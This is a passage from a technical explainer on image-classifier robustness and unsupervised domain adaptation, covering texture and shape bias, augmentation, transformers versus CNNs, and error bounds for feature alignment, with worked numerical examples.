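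If classifiers rely on texture, that would help explain why snow does so much damage, since it covers surfaces but leaves outlines largely intact. But later researchers have disputed what the experiment measured. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, which strengthens the texture cue. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

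Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary images. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the tiles. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the object's overall arrangement, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each observer kept.

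| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT, a plain transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin, a later transformer | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
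| CLIP's transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of a wheel or an ear, and that better training can reduce this reliance. This conclusion assumes that shuffling and smoothing remove comparable amounts of information, an assumption that Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) question in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. For each condition, they used a fixed set of hand-designed image features to compute J, the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. They defined the damage from an alteration as 1 − J(altered) ÷ J(clean). They also replaced shuffling, which creates artificial edges between tiles, with a smooth warping of the image. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which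 again suggests reliance on texture.

Jiang and colleagues fitted this measure to just 800 images, each described by up to 512 numbers, so it may partly reflect how far an image has moved from its clean version rather than how much class information it has lost.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture the original cue-conflict images showed. They built new images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and gave a model a score of 1 if it ranked the correct class first among all its classes, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on. Texture contributed 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the original images. Shape and texture don't conflict in the new images, so the test measures how well a network can use each cue, not which one prevails when they conflict.

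These results contradict each other less than the papers' titles suggest. Texture and local shape are both small-scale details, and a conventionally trained ResNet-50 relies on them more than people do. On OOD-CV-v2, its accuracy falls about as much with unusual shapes as with unusual textures, which does not support the view that texture alone matters.

### Backgrounds

An object's surroundings also help predict its class; fish, for example, are usually in water. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers depend on the background. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one test set the new background came from another picture of the same class, and in a second it came from a random class. Both sets have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy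 between them isolates the effect of a misleading background.

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% when the objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, and 76.3% when the backgrounds were random. Pasting and the loss of the original scene therefore lowered its accuracy by 14 points, and misleading backgrounds lowered it by another 6. Across five ImageNet-trained networks, the drop from misleading backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues also trained a classifier on the nine classes and, for 87.5% of the objects, found a background that made it output the background's class.

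Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information. Networks trained only on pictures with the object removed classified roughly 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Training on random backgrounds reduces dependence on the background. It raised accuracy by 17.3 points on the random-background test but lowered it on ordinary pictures, where the background is a useful clue. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) develops this idea further.

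OOD-CV's classification test crops out much of the background, yet ResNet-50 still scored almost 19 points lower when the context was unusual. Faster R-CNN, which must also find the object and so receives the whole picture, lost a third of its detection score. The larger loss is what we would expect if surroundings matter, although the two scores are not directly comparable.

### Noise, blur and the statistics of an image

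Corruption can also disrupt a classifier by changing its filters' outputs, even when a person hardly notices. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour outputs values near 0 in a smooth patch of sky. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 on every pixel gives those outputs a standard deviation of about 14, so later layers receive signs of edges all over an empty sky. Blur weakens the response to real edges. If it spreads a sudden step of 100 evenly over five pixels, the filter's response falls from 100 to 20.

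This is usually described by spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for broad areas of light and dark. Pixel noise adds high frequencies and blur removes them. Burgert and colleagues measured a blur that left only 31% of an image's high-frequency energy. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a similar blur reduced ResNet-50 to 64% of its normal accuracy, while removing colour reduced it to 88%.

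An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that the statistics of the training images affect robustness separately from shape. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. It classified by shape rather than texture far more often than the same network trained on the original photographs, and it was more robust to noise, altered contrast and almost every other distortion they tried. Only blur affected it more. Reliance on shape alone would not explain this, since blur leaves the outline visible. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain unusually many high frequencies, so the network came to rely on sharp edges.

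### Training on altered images

The repainted photographs are one form of data augmentation, in which altered training images keep their labels. AugMix and PixMix are two others.

**Stylised images.** Geirhos and colleagues paired every ImageNet photograph with a random choice from 79,434 paintings. A network turns both pictures into sets of feature maps, each showing where one kind of pattern occurs. The method then gives each of the photograph's maps the mean and standard deviation of the matching map from the painting:

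new value = painting's deviation × (old value − photo's mean) ÷ photo's deviation + painting's mean

If a feature map has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the photograph but mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the painting, a value of 3 becomes 8. A second network turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. This picture keeps the photograph's layout, but its texture no longer indicates its class.

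An ordinary ResNet-50 has the right class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary images but only 16.4% of stylised ones. Training on stylised images alone raised the share of its choices based on shape from 22% to 81%, but cut its top-choice accuracy on ordinary images from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds kept that accuracy at 74.6% and lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%.

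**AugMix.** This method makes milder changes:

1. It applies several short chains of random operations to copies of the image, such as a small rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of brightness levels.
2. It averages the resulting copies with random weights.
3. It blends this average with the original image, again with a random weight.

AugMix alters an image through several chains of operations, takes a weighted average of the results, and blends that average with the original. If three chains turn a pixel of brightness 120 into 100, 160 and 40, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 106. An equal blend with the original gives 113. Blending keeps the image close enough to the original for its label to stay correct. AugMix as first published also adds a penalty during training when the network's class probabilities differ between the original and its altered versions.

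**PixMix** uses outside pictures that have intricate structure but no class, such as fractals. In each of a few rounds, it picks either one of these pictures or an altered copy of the training image, and combines it with the current image by weighted addition or multiplication. The network then has to recognise a bus, for example, through a faint overlay of unfamiliar patterns.

Zhao and colleagues tried all three on OOD-CV-v2 and report that augmentation helps with changes in appearance (texture, context and weather) but slightly reduces accuracy under changes in geometry (shape and pose). Their results, shown here as changes in ResNet-50's accuracy in percentage points, only partly support this claim.

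| Test images | Stylised | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.7 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| Texture | +0.7 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Context | −1.7 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Weather | −1.7 | +3.0 | +4.1 |
| Shape | −3.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Pose | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Occlusion | −1.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

AugMix and PixMix improve accuracy under changes in weather and, less clearly, context, but hardly affect it under changes in texture. Under changes in shape or pose, they shift accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Only stylisation clearly lowers accuracy on unusual shapes, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images by nearly as much, so the effect is not specific to geometry.

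The claim of harm comes from the first version of OOD-CV, where all the augmentation methods reduced accuracy on shape and pose. AugMix lowered it by only 0.2 and 0.5 points, and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on the three appearance nuisances. The results in both versions suggest that these methods do little to help with shape and pose, which makes sense because none of them generates views of an object from a new side.

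The gains are also small compared with the losses. PixMix recovers 4.1 of the 12.4 points lost to weather and 1.3 of the 25.4 lost to occlusion. Stylisation does much better on ImageNet-C than on these real photographs. One likely reason is that Geirhos and colleagues retrained on all of ImageNet, while Zhao and colleagues used augmentation only in the final training on a few thousand pictures. Artificial snow may also be a poor guide to real snow.

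### Convolutional networks and transformers

In every layer, a vision transformer updates the features of each image patch using a weighted mix of the features of other patches. A patch showing a wheel can draw on one showing a windscreen from the first layer, while a CNN builds up such connections gradually. This might make transformers less dependent on small details, and several comparisons favour them. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey, reports that they consistently outperform CNNs on unseen domains and naturally occurring noise.

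The evidence from OOD-CV is against transformers being more robust to these shifts. Zhao and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, using the same training settings. Swin-T was slightly more accurate on ordinary images, but the two lost about the same amount of accuracy under each nuisance.

In many comparisons that favour transformers, the models differ in more than architecture. *In Transformer We Trust?* notes that early comparisons often set large, heavily pretrained transformers against smaller CNNs. In more recent work by Burgert and colleagues, the transformers are still larger, with about 87 million parameters each, while none of the CNNs has more than about 30 million. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers kept 83.6% of their accuracy under blur on average and CNNs 68.3%, but their transformers include one from CLIP and others with elaborate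 training recipes. Their plain ViT kept 73.1%, less than the 75.5% kept by EfficientNet, a CNN.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) compares models by which spatial frequencies most affect their predictions. The transformers form a separate group and are generally more robust than the CNNs, although EfficientNet can match them. The number of parameters did not predict robustness, so size alone probably doesn't explain the transformers' advantage.

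Dünkel and colleagues compare better-matched models on the generated styles and weather of CNS-Bench. These models have similar numbers of parameters and the same labelled training data. The table gives their relative corruption error, as on ImageNet-C (lower is better).

| Model | Type | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | Scans the patches in sequence | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 | Transformer, modern training | 0.610 |
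| ConvNeXt | Modern CNN | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | Older CNN | 0.790 |
| ViT | Transformer, basic training | 0.926 |

The best transformer beats the best CNN, but the worst model is also a transformer. DeiT3 and ViT have almost the same architecture and differ mainly in training, yet the gap between them is four times the gap between DeiT3 and ConvNeXt. Training also matters for CNNs. In Burgert and colleagues' results, modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept under the 6 × 6 shuffle. The training recipe therefore seems to matter more than the choice between a transformer and a CNN.

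Design still matters within a family. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tests a ConvNeXt built so that rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates its features in the same way, so it does not have to learn each pattern separately in four orientations. It beat the ordinary ConvNeXt by 2.3 points in detecting tumours on slides from new hospitals, by 1.5 points on a new collection of scenes and by 15.3 points on a new collection of dog photographs.

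## Matching the features of source and target images

The augmentations and training recipes described so far don't use images from the target domain. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) does, and many UDA methods train the backbone so that source and target images produce features with the same distribution. The reasoning is that if the head receives the same mix of features from snowy photographs as from clear ones, it should classify both about equally well. This reasoning draws on a theorem that limits how far target error can exceed source error. But one term in the theorem depends on target labels, and most problems with feature matching come from that term.

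### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study problems with two classes. They fix a set H of classifiers, for instance all those that a particular network can produce with different weights, and prove that every classifier h in H satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ*

**Source error** is the share of source images that h misclassifies. Held-out labelled source images give an estimate of it.

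**The divergence d** measures how much the disagreement between classifiers in H changes from one domain to the other. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs in H. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 3% of daytime photographs and 23% of snowy ones, ½ d is 20 percentage points. Estimating d requires images from both domains but no labels.

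**The joint error λ*** is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. Estimating it requires target labels.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. Whenever h is wrong on a target image, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½ d. Whenever they disagree on a source image, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, suppose h misclassifies 5% of source images, while h* misclassifies 2% of source images and 4% of target images. If ½ d is 20 percentage points, the target error of h is at most 5 + 20 + (2 + 4) = 31%.

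Ben-David and colleagues estimate a divergence from unlabelled images by training a second classifier to tell source images from target images. If the best such classifier misidentifies 10% of each, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. If it does no better than guessing, the divergence is 0. For the bound above, this domain classifier must be able to represent every pattern of disagreement between two members of H. Finding the best one is computationally intractable, so in practice researchers use an ordinary trained network instead, and the estimate is too low if that network misses a difference.

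Working from a finite sample adds another term. With m unlabelled images from each domain, and a probability δ that the bound fails, it is

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) ÷ m]

where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on ten features have a VC dimension of 11. With 10,000 images per domain and δ = 0.05, the extra term is already about 60 percentage points, and it takes a million images to bring it down to 7. For a deep network the bound easily exceeds 100%, so it can't predict an error rate. It has mattered mainly as a guide to what training should make small.

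### Methods that reduce the divergence

An earlier paper, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, had already tied successful adaptation to the choice of features. The bound applies to features as well as to images, and a backbone can change its features during training. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the usual training objective as

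source classification loss + α × distance between source and target features

where α sets how much the distance matters. The two parts correspond to the first two terms of the bound. Nothing in the objective corresponds to λ*, which these methods assume stays small. The main difference between them is how they measure the distance.

**MMD**, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares average similarities. A common measure of the similarity of two feature vectors a and b is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ 2σ²), which is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The loss is

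MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k between source and target

A single feature might have values 0 and 2 in the source and 1 and 1 in the target. Its mean is 1 in both, so comparing means shows no difference. With σ = 1, the three averages of k are 0.57, 1 and 0.61, which give an MMD² of about 0.35, so the loss detects the difference in spread. The result depends on σ, because all features look similar when σ is very large and different when it is very small.

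**CORAL**, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. In its deep-learning version the loss is

‖C(source) − C(target)‖² ÷ 4n²

where n is the number of features and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. If two features have variances 4 and 2 and covariance 1 in the source, and variances 1 and 2 and covariance 0 in the target, the squared differences add up to 9 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 11 and the loss is 11 ÷ 16, or about 0.69. A covariance does not change when every value rises by the same amount. In the earlier example of headlights that add 3 to every vehicle's score, CORAL's loss would therefore be zero even though the old cut-off fails completely. Some implementations also penalise the difference in means for this reason.

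**DANN**, the domain-adversarial neural network of Ganin and Lempitsky, learns its own distance. It adds a discriminator to the backbone and head, a small network that predicts from the features which domain an image comes from. One training step runs as follows:

1. The backbone computes features for a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images.
2. The head classifies the source images, which gives a classification loss.
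3. The discriminator predicts the domain of every image, which gives a domain loss.
4. Backpropagation computes gradients, which show how each weight affects each loss. The head's weights move to lower the classification loss, and the discriminator's weights move to lower the domain loss.
5. Between the discriminator and the backbone sits the gradient reversal layer. It passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient of the domain loss by −α on the way back. The backbone's weights therefore move to lower the classification loss and raise the domain loss.

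Suppose that increasing one backbone weight would raise the classification loss at a rate of 0.2 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training on both losses would use the sum, 0.7, and reduce the weight. With α = 1, the reversal layer changes the sum to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so training increases the weight instead. This raises the classification loss slightly but makes the domain harder to predict from the features. If the discriminator ends up doing no better than chance, the estimated divergence is zero. Ganin and Lempitsky start α at 0 and raise it gradually because the discriminator's early predictions are mostly noise.

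**CDAN**, the conditional domain adversarial network, also gives the discriminator information about the predicted classes, by multiplying every feature by every class probability and using the products as input. The daytime car with features (3, 1) and a 73% probability for "car" would give 2.19 and 0.73 for "car", and 0.81 and 0.27 for "bus". The discriminator can then detect that predicted cars have different features in snow, even when the overall feature distributions match. The benefit depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the head classifies snowy cars as buses, CDAN matches their features to those of daytime buses.

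**MCD**, or maximum classifier discrepancy, has no discriminator and stays closest to the definition of d. It puts two heads on one backbone and repeats three steps:

1. Train the backbone and both heads to classify the source images.
2. Hold the backbone fixed and train the heads to disagree as much as possible on target images while still classifying the source images correctly.
3. Hold the heads fixed and train the backbone to make them agree on the target images.

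MCD measures disagreement as the average absolute difference between the two heads' class probabilities. If one head gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.4, 0.6), the disagreement is 0.5. Two heads that both classify the source correctly hardly disagree there, so their disagreement on the target is close to the gap that defines ½ d. MCD only moves target features out of the regions where classifiers that fit the source could still differ, and doesn't require the source and target feature distributions to be equal.

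DANN and CDAN also require choosing the size of the discriminator. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives an error bound for adversarial training combined with contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing the features of different images. The part of the bound concerning the domains depends on the complexity of both the backbone and the discriminator. A more flexible discriminator can detect subtler differences, but it presumably needs more unlabelled images to do so reliably.

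### Perfect alignment, wrong labels

In their 2019 paper on invariant representations, Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which the features align perfectly and the source error is zero, yet the classifier gets every target image wrong. Each "image" is a single number x. Source images are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target images between 1 and 2. A classifier that assigns class 1 when x is between −½ and 1½ and class 0 otherwise labels every image in both domains correctly, so λ* is 0.

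The backbone now adds 1 to every source image and subtracts 1 from every target image.

| Domain | Image x | True class | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to −½ | 0 | 0 to ½ |
| Source | −½ to 0 | 1 | ½ to 1 |
| Target | 1 to 1½ | 1 | 0 to ½ |
| Target | 1½ to 2 | 0 | ½ to 1 |

Both domains' features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every distance between the two feature distributions is zero. But the classes are reversed. A source image at −0.2 and a target image at 1.8 both have the feature 0.8, but the first belongs to class 1 and the second to class 0. Any class the head predicts for 0.8 is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other. The same holds for every feature value, so source error and target error always sum to 1, and reducing source error increases target error. For example, a head with 10% source error has 90% target error.

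This is consistent with the bound. For classifiers that use these features, the best joint error has risen from 0 to 100%, so the bound allows a target error of 0 + 0 + 100%. MCD would not detect the problem, because two heads that both fit the source make the same wrong prediction on every target image.

A backbone that maps each target image to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have solved the task. The target features are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but now 1.8 becomes 0.2 and the classes line up. Both backbones reach the lowest possible value of the training objective, though the x − 1 backbone has 100% target error and the 2 − x backbone has none. Unlabelled images aren't enough to tell which is correct, so the result depends on which solution the network's design and training happen to favour.

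Johansson and colleagues give a related example, adapted here to pictures. Suppose buses and cars are equally common in both domains. In the source, every bus is on a dry road and every car is on a wet one, while in the target the buses are on wet roads and the cars on dry ones. A backbone that keeps only the shape of the vehicle produces matching features and a correct classifier. One that keeps only the wetness of the road also produces matching features, since half the roads are wet in each domain, but its classifier is right on every source picture and wrong on every target picture.

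They also prove why the hidden term tends to increase. Fixing a backbone limits the choice to classifiers that use its features. With fewer pairs of classifiers to compare, the largest gap in disagreement, d, can only shrink or stay the same, while the lowest joint error, λ*, can only grow or stay the same. Training that reduces d may therefore increase λ*, by an amount nobody can observe.

Zhao and colleagues derived another upper bound that replaces λ* with the distance between the correct labelling rules of the two domains. This makes the requirement easier to see, since matching the features is enough if a given feature vector has the same correct label in both domains. Checking this condition still requires target labels. Covariate shift guarantees that the condition holds for the original images, but as the examples show, it may not hold for the features a backbone computes from them.

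### When the class proportions differ

Aligning the features also causes errors when some classes are more common in the target than in the source. Suppose half the source images show cars and half show buses, while 90% of the target images show cars. Suppose also that the features align perfectly and the head makes no mistakes on the source. The head then outputs "car" for half the source images, and for half the target images too, because their features have the same distribution. Since 90% of the target images show cars, the head mislabels cars as buses in at least 40% of the target images.

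Allowing some source error doesn't remove the problem. The head classifies the same share of images as cars in both domains, but the true shares are 40 percentage points apart, so its source and target errors must sum to at least 40%. If cars and buses look the same in both domains, this is pure label shift. A source-only model with no source error would then make no target errors either, so feature matching creates all of the error.

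Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance D, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap, and show that

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (D(class proportions) − D(features))²

whenever the class proportions are further apart than the features. Better alignment lowers D(features) and so raises the minimum error. For proportions of 50/50 and 90/10 with perfect alignment, this formula gives only about 7%, much less than the 40% from counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always tight, and in their own counterexample, where the class proportions are equal, it gives 0 although the errors sum to 1. Giving each domain its own backbone does not help, because the bound still applies. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and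 Generalized Label Shift*, extend it to any number of classes and to CDAN, so conditioning on predicted classes is no escape either.

Two sets of experiments with DANN fit this account. Zhao and colleagues transferred classifiers between three digit collections: MNIST (handwritten), USPS (from mail) and SVHN (house numbers). On all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. They attribute the decline to differences in class proportions between source and target. That may not be the whole explanation, because Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe the classes in the standard adaptation sets, including MNIST and USPS, as fairly balanced. Matching the wrong digits with each other, as in the counterexample, could also contribute.

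The experiment by Johansson and colleagues better isolates the effect of class proportions. They used MNIST as both source and target and removed more and more digits from the target. Every remaining target digit still had labelled source examples of the same kind, so source-only training was enough, but DANN got steadily worse as they removed digits. They then replaced the target with MNIST-M, in which photographs overlay the digits. DANN helped while the proportions differed only slightly, but its advantage over source-only training disappeared as the difference grew.

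They also kept DANN's features and trained a new head on them with target labels. The new head did almost as well as a model trained entirely on the target. The features therefore still contained enough information to tell the digits apart, but the digits were no longer in the regions where the head trained on the source would classify them correctly.

### Target images unlike any source image

Matching distributions is stricter than necessary when the source images already cover everything that occurs in the target. In the earlier example of covariate shift, the share of snowy pictures rises by 70 points, but reweighting can correct this because the source contains pictures with and without snow. If the source instead has only clear pictures and 10% of the target pictures show fog, the proportions differ by just 10 points, but there are no labeled foggy pictures to learn from. Johansson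 and colleagues give an example in which MMD is likewise larger for the solvable problem.

What matters in their analysis is overlapping support, meaning that the source contains some images wherever the target does. They propose a bound with three parts:

- The source error, reweighted to match the target wherever source features are common enough.
- A penalty for target features that fall where the source has hardly any.
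- The error that arises when the backbone discards information that matters more in the target than in the source.

The first two parts can be estimated without target labels, but the third cannot. That part is zero if the backbone discards nothing, so that each image could be recovered from its features. But such a backbone can't bring separate domains together, so photographs and drawings would remain as far apart in feature space as they were in pixels. For a backbone that does bring them together, the bound still includes this unknown part.

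Adaptation can work in practice even when the source and target images do not overlap in pixel space. MNIST digits are grey and MNIST-M digits are in colour, yet Johansson and colleagues cite target accuracies above 55% for training on source images alone and above 80% when unlabelled target images are added. Some features of a digit, such as its outline, evidently survive the change. But success on this pair of datasets doesn't show that another pair will have such features.

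### What no algorithm can do

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, under the usual assumptions, a cleverer method could not avoid these failures. The paper considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence d and a small joint error λ*. A small d and a small λ* are together enough for adaptation, as the bound shows, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

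An example with 2,000 points on a line, alternating between source and target, shows why a small λ* is necessary. Every source point belongs to class 0 and every target point to class 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both domains, so none changes its label. Each classifier in H is a cut-off that assigns class 1 to points on its left and class 0 to points on its right. Two cut-offs disagree only on the points between them, which include almost equal numbers of source and target points, so ½ d is at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet the cut-off that fits the source assigns class 0 everywhere and misclassifies every target point.

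No algorithm can do better in general. If every target point had belonged to class 0 instead, the labelled source points and the unlabelled target points would have been the same. An algorithm given only these data can't distinguish the two cases, and its errors in them sum to 100%. So for any algorithm, there is a labelling for which its target error is 50% or more with a probability of at least one half.

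A second pair of tasks shows the danger of reweighting. Source points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 belong to class 0, and the rest belong to class 1. All target points lie between 0.9 and 1. The cut-off with the lowest source error, 10%, is at 0.7, and it assigns every target point to class 0. Reweighting the source to resemble the target gives all the weight to points above 0.9 and moves the cut-off to 1, which assigns every target point to class 1.

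Reweighting reduces the error from 100% to 0 if the target points belong to class 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they belong to class 0. The training data are the same in both cases. In this simple version, the second task violates the covariate shift assumption, since the same points have different labels in the two domains. The proof avoids this by interleaving source and target points above 0.9, so that covariate shift holds and λ* is small in both tasks.

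The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also states that making the distributions look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information. Unlabelled target images can still help under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the total number of images needed grows without bound as the number of possible images increases, even when the classes are simple to separate. But they also describe settings in which most of the images needed can be unlabelled target images, while the number of labelled source images stays at the level needed for ordinary learning.

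### Reweighting the classes

One response to the lower bound is to match the features of each class, instead of the overall features, when class proportions differ. Matching both is impossible. If cars have the same feature distribution in both domains, and so do buses, a domain with 50% cars has a different overall distribution from one with 90% cars. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove this for any backbone under label shift, provided that no class's feature distribution is a combination of the others'.

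Tachet des Combes and colleagues replace overall matching with a condition they call generalised label shift. It holds if p(features | class) is the same in both domains, even if the class proportions differ. Unlike ordinary label shift, it allows cars to look different in snow, as long as the backbone gives them features with the same distribution as those of daytime cars.

Under this condition, the guarantee is stronger than the original bound and contains no λ*. The source and target errors sum to at most twice the highest error rate on any source class. If the head misclassifies no more than 5% of any class in the source, the two errors sum to at most 10%, whatever the class proportions in the target.

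The remaining difficulty is to match the features of each class without target labels. The method weights each source image by its class's proportion in the target divided by that class's proportion in the source, then matches the weighted source features to the target features as a whole. If cars and buses are split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target, each car gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 and each bus a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The method estimates the unknown target proportions from the classifier's predictions, as in the earlier motorbike example.

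Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of source cars and 80% of source buses, and outputs "car" for 83% of the target images. With half the source images in each class, the weights w have to satisfy two equations:

- 0.45 w(car) + 0.10 w(bus) = 0.83
- 0.05 w(car) + 0.40 w(bus) = 0.17

The solution is 1.8 and 0.2, the correct weights. Since small errors in the measured shares can distort this solution, Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for the non-negative weights that fit best. They update the weights after each pass through the data by averaging the new estimate with the old one.

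They added this reweighting to DANN and CDAN and tested both on 100 pairs of digit sets with artificially changed class proportions. The reweighted DANN beat the original on all 100 pairs, by 6.6 points on average, and the reweighted CDAN beat the original on 94, by 2.3 points on average. The gains grew with the difference in class proportions, as the lower bound suggests. For half of the classes in the synthetic-to-real set VisDA-2017, they kept only 30% of the source images. DANN then reached 52.9%, less than four points above the source-only model, and reweighting raised this to 60.2%. Using the true class weights gave 62.1%, so the estimated weights achieved most of the possible gain. These figures are each model's best test accuracy during training, which is a form of oracle selection. This probably favours the original DANN, whose accuracy tends to decline later in training.

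The method assumes that every target class occurs in the source, that the classifier's pattern of errors allows a unique solution for the weights, and that training finds a backbone that gives each class the same features in both domains. The last assumption is the most important, and unlabelled images can't confirm it. In the counterexample with numbers between −1 and 2, each class is equally common in both domains, so the correct weights are all 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Generalised label shift does not hold there because the backbone has swapped the classes.

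Training can also get stuck on wrong weights. Suppose DANN has aligned the 90/10 target with an unweighted 50/50 source. The classifier then labels half the target images as cars, so the estimated weights are 1 and 1, the same weights that produced the faulty alignment. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the weights stop changing once alignment is complete and source error is zero, but not that training reaches the correct ones. Training therefore has to correct the weights before the features settle. In their digit experiments, the weights came close to the true values but did not fully converge.

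Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, attach the weights to features instead of classes. Their bound has two parts. The first measures how much the weighted feature distributions differ between domains, and the second measures how much the labels differ for the same feature vector. With suitable weights, both parts can be zero even if the class proportions differ. Computing the second part requires target labels, so their method uses the classifier's own predictions instead. In tests with strongly altered source class proportions, it remained accurate while methods based on plain feature matching deteriorated. But the method assumes, as CDAN does, that the predictions are mostly right.

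### Average cases instead of worst cases

The impossibility theorems concern worst-case tasks, and real target domains may be easier. A backbone that swaps cars and buses between day and night is possible, but perhaps unlikely. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* calls the classical bounds overly pessimistic for this reason and analyses the average error over many tasks instead. It assumes covariate shift throughout and starts from a probability distribution over tasks, each consisting of a source, a target and a correct labelling rule.

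In the counterexample, the source lies between −1 and 0 and the target between 1 and 2. Suppose that in nine tasks out of ten, target images below 1½ belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0, while in the tenth the classes are swapped. The data look the same in every task, so the best algorithm always assumes the more common labelling. Its error is 0% in nine tasks and 100% in the tenth, or 10% on average. A worst-case analysis would show only that the algorithm fails on some task.

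In general, the best algorithm gives each target image the label that is most probable given everything observed. The paper measures the remaining uncertainty by the average entropy U of those label probabilities. Entropy is 0 bits when the label is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. With two classes, the expected error of any algorithm is at least U² ÷ 4 plus the square of the lowest achievable error. In the nine-in-ten example, U is 0.47 bits, so this lower limit is about 6.5%, compared with a lowest achievable error of 10%. If both labellings are equally likely, U is 1 bit and the limit is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. With k classes, where k is more than two, the limit is (U − 1) ÷ log₂(k − 1), which is above zero only when U exceeds 1 bit.

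This approach can separate hard tasks from easy ones when the divergence between the domains does not. But it explicitly requires the probabilities of the different tasks, and nobody knows them for a move from daytime photographs to snow or drawings.

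## Self-training: learning from the model's own predictions

Feature matching uses the target images only for their overall distribution. Self-training gives each of them a label. In its basic form it repeats four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source images.
2. Predict a class for every target image.
3. Keep the predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 95%. These are the pseudo-labels.
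4. Train again on the source images and the pseudo-labelled target images, then go back to step 2.

Some versions change the threshold over time. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers it as training progresses, so later rounds admit more images.

Self-training adds no new information about the true labels, so it is not obvious why it should help. One round of self-training on the earlier car-and-bus example shows how it can help and how it can do harm.

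### One round with numbers

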